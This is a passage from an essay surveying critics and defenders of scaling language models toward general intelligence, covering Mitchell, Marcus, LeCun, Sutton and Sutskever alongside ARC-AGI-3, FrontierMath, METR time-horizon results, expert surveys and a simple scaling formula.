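Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the tree analogy to language models the year after GPT-3 appeared. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four assumptions that she thought made researchers overconfident, including that narrow abilities lie on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of this assumption include Deep Blue, which people hailed as the first step of a revolution, and GPT-3, which people called a "step toward general intelligence". She quotes Dreyfus's monkey version of the analogy, which he credited to his brother Stuart.

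Another assumption is that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, although programs mastered Go while charades was still far beyond them. Mitchell also thinks researchers mislead themselves with names. If they call a test "reading comprehension", people will conclude that a high-scoring program comprehends what it reads, when it may only have picked up statistical regularities in the questions. She took this criticism from Drew McDermott, who suggested in 1976 that a programmer with a procedure called "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood anything.

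The remaining assumption, that intelligence depends only on the brain and not on the body, affects the hardware claim. Geoffrey Hinton had said that the largest networks had billions of connections while the brain had trillions, and that he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell doubted that matching the brain's size would be enough. She quoted Brooks's complaint that Moore's law had kept researchers believing they were making progress when perhaps they weren't.

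Like Dreyfus and Lenat before her, Mitchell expected common sense to be the obstacle. Her idea of common sense included a store of facts, but also what infants know about space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to form general concepts and draw analogies. Deep networks often lacked these abilities in 2021, and they made strange errors when a situation differed from their training data.

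Her argument is hard to test because she named no score or date at which the method would stop improving. She also wrote that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would be enough. Her clearest forecast was that AI would probably keep going through cycles of enthusiasm and collapse. No collapse had come by October 2026, but the earlier cycles took a decade or more.

### Marcus and the better ladder

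Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, had used a version of the analogy long before GPT-3. He wrote about deep learning in The New Yorker in 2012 that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon", and later put the line on his slides. His 2022 Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* begins with a failed forecast by Hinton, who was on the other side of the dispute. Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously read scans better within five years. Marcus observed that six years later, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

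Many people took the title as a prediction that deep learning would stop improving, and they bring it up when a strong new model appears. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus insisted in May 2026 that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, by which he means making models bigger and training them on more data without adding anything else. He told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

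In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars on the premise of pure scaling without producing AGI. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed the public. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport judged it slightly better than earlier models for some purposes and worse for others. Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that the backlash was proving Marcus right.

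### Learning from text or from the world

Yann LeCun, who led the development of convolutional networks at AT&T, left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models. According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs*, he thinks language models are a dead end because they can't plan, predict the consequences of their actions or model the physical world. For instance, a language model can generate the sentence "a glass will break if it falls off a table" because people have written this many times, but a robot has to predict what will happen to a particular glass if it moves its arm ten centimetres to the left.

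LeCun's new company trains networks to predict an abstract description of what comes next, rather than every pixel. In a film of a road, for example, the network should learn to predict the cars and ignore the movement of each leaf on the trees, which nobody can predict and a driver doesn't need to.

In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble asks whether language models are a "commercially viable local maximum". A local maximum is a minor peak, and Minsky feared that hill-climbing programs would get stuck on one. This is the tree analogy in mathematical terms. LeCun holds roughly the same view of language models, and thinks a whole industry is stuck on such a peak.

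LeCun doesn't expect new ways of training the same models to help. Kim's *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI* (2025) quotes him saying that synthetic data, thousands of human trainers and improvements to reinforcement learning are "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that "AI sucks" and that systems which handle language well fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he accepts that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but calls them "completely useless" for video and for signals from industrial sensors. He thinks this explains why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. In September 2026 he again called language models "not a viable path" to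 human-level intelligence.

Richard Sutton's criticism is more surprising, because people often defend the scaling of language models by citing "The Bitter Lesson", his essay on general methods and computing power. In a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Patel that language models do use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since people wrote their training text.

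Sutton's argument starts from McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If a system has a goal, some actions are better than others, and it can find out which by trying them. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but that training doesn't show whether saying it would have worked. Patel objected that predicting the next word is a goal. Sutton replied that it isn't a goal about the world, because a correct prediction doesn't change anything in the world. He also said that a model doesn't learn from an unexpected reply, because its weights stay the same whatever the user says next.

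Sutton predicted that language models will reach the limits of human data and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. Patel suggested starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton saw no reason this had to fail, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

Go supports Sutton's argument, since AlphaZero became stronger than AlphaGo without human games. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who won each one. A robot cannot fall millions of times while learning to walk, and a company cannot launch a product millions of times to learn what sells. Where so many trials are impractical, a record of what other people tried is much more useful than it is in Go.

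In a later interview with Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. If so, climbing a tree to reach the moon is a poor analogy for them, because the climber covers almost none of the distance. He and Javed have founded a company to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

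Marcus, LeCun and Sutton agree that language models will not reach general intelligence but disagree about what to add. Marcus wants symbolic reasoning, LeCun wants models of the physical world and Sutton wants learning by trial and error.

### Training by reward and longer answers

Since 2024, laboratories have changed how they train and run their best models, so the meaning of "scaling language models" is no longer obvious. The first stage, pre-training, still teaches the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Laboratories then add much more reinforcement learning than they used to. The model writes out a long solution to a problem whose answer a program can check. Training then makes every step of that solution more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong.

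Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, explains the main drawback of reinforcement learning in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. A solution may take thousands of steps, and in the simplest version of the method the model learns nothing until it reaches the end. Sutskever expects laboratories to use value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

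Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts give it about ten correct solutions to learn from. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof, even over many attempts. Friedberg's random programs had the same problem. Pre-training avoids it because a model that has learned from human text can succeed occasionally from the start. This supports Patel's side of the argument with Sutton, at least for mathematics and programming.

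Laboratories also use more compute when the model answers. The model can write thousands of words of intermediate reasoning before it replies, or make many separate attempts. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution. After $n$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

This comes to 51 percent after 14 attempts and 95 percent after 59. Without a reliable check, the extra attempts help much less, because nobody knows which of the 59 solutions to keep. People usually fall back on the most common answer, which works only if the model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. Models have advanced so fast in mathematics and programming partly because a proof checker or a test can often verify solutions in those fields.

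Bigger training runs therefore account for only part of the recent progress. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it expected to gain from scaling up pre-training again. This supports Marcus's claim that pure scaling was reaching its limits. But GPT-5 was not a test of pure scaling, so its poor reception was weak evidence that scaling had failed.

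Sutskever's view of the period changed as well. In an earlier interview with Patel, when he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, one chapter was headed "New ideas are overrated". By November 2025 he was calling 2012–2020 an age of research and 2020–2025 an age of scaling, and he thought research had become the priority again, "just with big computers". Scaling had suited companies because it was a low-risk investment, while nobody can know in advance what research will produce. But the supply of text for pre-training is finite, and he thought that 100 times the scale would make a difference but not transform everything.

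Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He also suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, choose training problems similar to the tests they want to score well on.

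Sutskever doesn't think neural networks are a dead end. When Patel suggested that value functions might be too hard to learn, Sutskever answered that there is nothing deep learning can't do. He thinks ideas are scarce but still wants big computers to try them on, so he accepts the weak form of the hardware claim.

Whether language models from GPT-3 to 2026 share one method depends on how broadly one defines it. If the method is next-word prediction with more text and parameters, the models of 2026 are more than a scaled-up GPT-3, and nobody knows how far pre-training alone would have got. If it is gradient descent on large neural networks, the method has stayed the same and laboratories have found new ways to use compute. Sutton's 2019 essay supports the broader definition because it emphasises search and learning, and laboratories use both when they have a model make many attempts at a problem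 and train it on the successful ones.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the best available tests of Mitchell's claim that deep networks cannot apply what they have learned to new situations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, gives players small interactive puzzles without instructions, and they have to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent under ARC Prize's revised scoring. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

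Astra also scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, the program that connects a model to a task. In this test, the harness shows the model the current state of the puzzle, passes on the model's move, and determines how much of the earlier game the model can still see. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so in a long game something has to summarise or discard the older moves. The 62.7 percent score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The 99.9 percent score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing this text.

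The right figure for comparing models, or for comparing March with September, is 62.7 percent. The other figure is more useful for understanding why Astra failed on the Standard harness. If the same model can solve nearly everything once it has better notes, it mostly failed because it lost track of the game rather than because it couldn't work out the rules. People designed the note-keeping, and a critic can object to that, just as Brooks objected that people had designed convolutional layers. But keeping notes is useful in almost any long task, so it is a much more general contribution than the thousands of chess patterns in Deep Blue's chips.

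The rise in mathematics was almost as steep. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, the best model solved about 5 percent in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Some correct answers may therefore have been marked wrong in 2025. But even if Astra had faced seven more problems and failed them all, it would have scored about 84 percent, so the change of set cannot explain most of the rise.

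After GPT-5, Newport asked whether AI might not get much better, but on tests like these it did within about a year. The results also count against Mitchell's pessimism about abstraction, though a company can build thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, much as Sutskever's first student would practice. They count against LeCun's claim that language models can't plan, at least in a simulated world where the consequences of a move appear at once.

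Language models' successes in mathematics hardly affect Sutton's argument, which had excluded the subject. When Patel pointed out that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that a system can work out consequences in mathematics by calculation but has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves. These successes don't affect LeCun's claim about sensors and robots either.

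Other people have concluded that AGI is already here, but ARC Prize has said that it does not share this conclusion. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects to Chen and colleagues (2026), who counted success on the Turing test as evidence of AGI, on the grounds that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. He is right, for the same reason that winning at chess did not entail it. But benchmark failures were part of the evidence for the dead-end claim, so critics should become less confident in that claim when the failures disappear.

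### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 50 minutes for the best Claude model when METR first published its results.

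METR later measured time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It gave no exact figure for the last because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its calculation, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

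*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* quotes METR's original extrapolation, in which the horizon passes a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about 14 months, around the middle of 2027. The trend is therefore ahead of METR's first forecast, though nobody can confirm this without longer tasks.

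The most interesting part of METR's curve depends on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* criticises the fact that 14 prompts drove the discussion of AI in 2025. Tasks with a clear score are also easier than most work. METR's paper made its forecast conditional on the results generalising to real software projects, where an employee may first have to find out what the customer wants.

When people panicked over the figure for Mythos, Marcus objected that the graph covers only software and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on a broader index of capabilities. He compared people who extend the curve indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to weigh a trillion pounds by college. He also credited much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and verify code, and took this as support for his view that networks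 need them.

He also argued that 50 percent is a low bar. How much this matters can be estimated by assuming that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its chance of finishing a 16-hour task is 50 percent, its chance of finishing a task of $t$ hours is

$$0.5^{t/16}.$$

The table shows the longest task the model could complete with greater reliability, and how long it would take to reach 16 hours at that reliability if time horizons kept doubling every four months.

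| Required success rate | Longest task | Time until 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | Already there |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | About 7 months |
| 95% | 71 minutes | About 15 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | About 24 months |

Marcus is right that the difference is enormous, since a company that needs 99 percent reliability could hand over only tasks that take 14 minutes, not two working days. But if the trend holds, needing that reliability delays the effect by only about two years. His objection would be more serious if reliability improved more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. That could easily happen, because a model may make some kinds of mistake on short and long tasks alike.

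### Research tasks and expert forecasts

Language models do much worse on open-ended research than on tests with a clear answer. In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's published results on real research tasks and judged them to be flat in a year when other scores rose steeply. This is one person's reading of one company's figures, but these tasks are closer to AI researchers' daily work than mathematics problems are.

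In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had much the same result. Two papers are far too few to measure a success rate, and authors may judge work on their own subject harshly. Still, the results fit Sutskever's description of a student who has practised every standard problem but lacks judgment about which results are worth having.

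In surveys, researchers have expressed more doubt about scaling than the companies have. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. TechSpot reported that 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered current AI approaches in general, not only language models.

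The 76 percent is probably a share of far fewer than 475 people, because AAAI (2025) let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose AI systems with bodies. If the share for AGI was between those two, only about 110 to 200 people gave the pessimistic answer. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 19 percent in company research, so few had seen the newest models before release. Those who doubted scaling may also have been the most eager to answer the question.

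According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the limits that concerned the AAAI panel that wrote the report included weak long-term planning, the inability to learn continuously, and the lack of a structured memory of past events. METR's results suggest that planning has since improved a great deal. Higher scores on a fixed test don't address Sutton's complaint that the models can't keep learning.

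In a more recent survey, conducted in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AGI would arrive. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050, which together imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

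The same institute found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both findings can hold, because an expert can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that high scores will not add up to general intelligence soon. But experts have predicted too little progress on the part of the forecast that others could check, which is a reason for caution about relying on their long timelines.

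### Telling a tree from a continuum

A scaling formula can describe both of the cases that Dreyfus distinguished in 1965, ever costlier progress and a tree with a top. Let $C$ be the compute and let the error rate on some set of tasks be

$$E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

If people can do the tasks reliably and $E$ is close to zero, the method is on a continuum with what people do, however much compute the later gains may take. If $E$ is large, the method has a performance limit that extra compute will never overcome. The table compares a method with $E = 0$, $A = 50\%$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ with a method that has $E = 30\%$, $A = 20\%$ and $\alpha = 0.3$.

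| Compute | Error rate, continuum | Error rate, tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 25.1% | 32.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6% | 30.3% |

A test would need around 200,000 questions to tell the two methods apart after a tenfold increase in compute, but only a few hundred after a thousandfold increase. Both sides can therefore see what they expected in the same early results, as they did in 1965 with the checkers and chess programs.

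If scaling language models cannot reach human ability, the error rate on some tasks would level off well above the human one despite several tenfold increases in compute, including compute for reinforcement learning and for answering. This is most likely to happen on tasks the critics have named, such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar house, learning a job over several months, or choosing research questions. The case would be much stronger if another method then did better with the same compute, because that would rule out the tasks themselves as the cause.

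To show a continuum, a laboratory would have to correctly predict from small training runs how well a larger model will do at tasks of this kind. The tasks should be ones that nobody trained the model for and that no program can grade. If Kirgis and colleagues repeated their study with dozens of papers and each new model, and the authors accepted a steadily rising share of the results, the dead-end claim would lose much of its support.

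It is difficult to test whether scaling has reached a limit because laboratories change their methods every few months. When a model improves after someone adds a tool or a new kind of training, Marcus can say that scaling needed help, and a defender of scaling can say that the improvement took more compute. They could avoid this argument by stating in advance which additions would count and what score they expect. Marcus partly did this in May 2026, when he guessed that Mythos would score under 20 percent, and perhaps under 10, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how many online jobs an AI system can complete. One low score would show only how well Mythos performed. Evidence of a limit would require a series of scores that stopped rising while laboratories kept adding compute.
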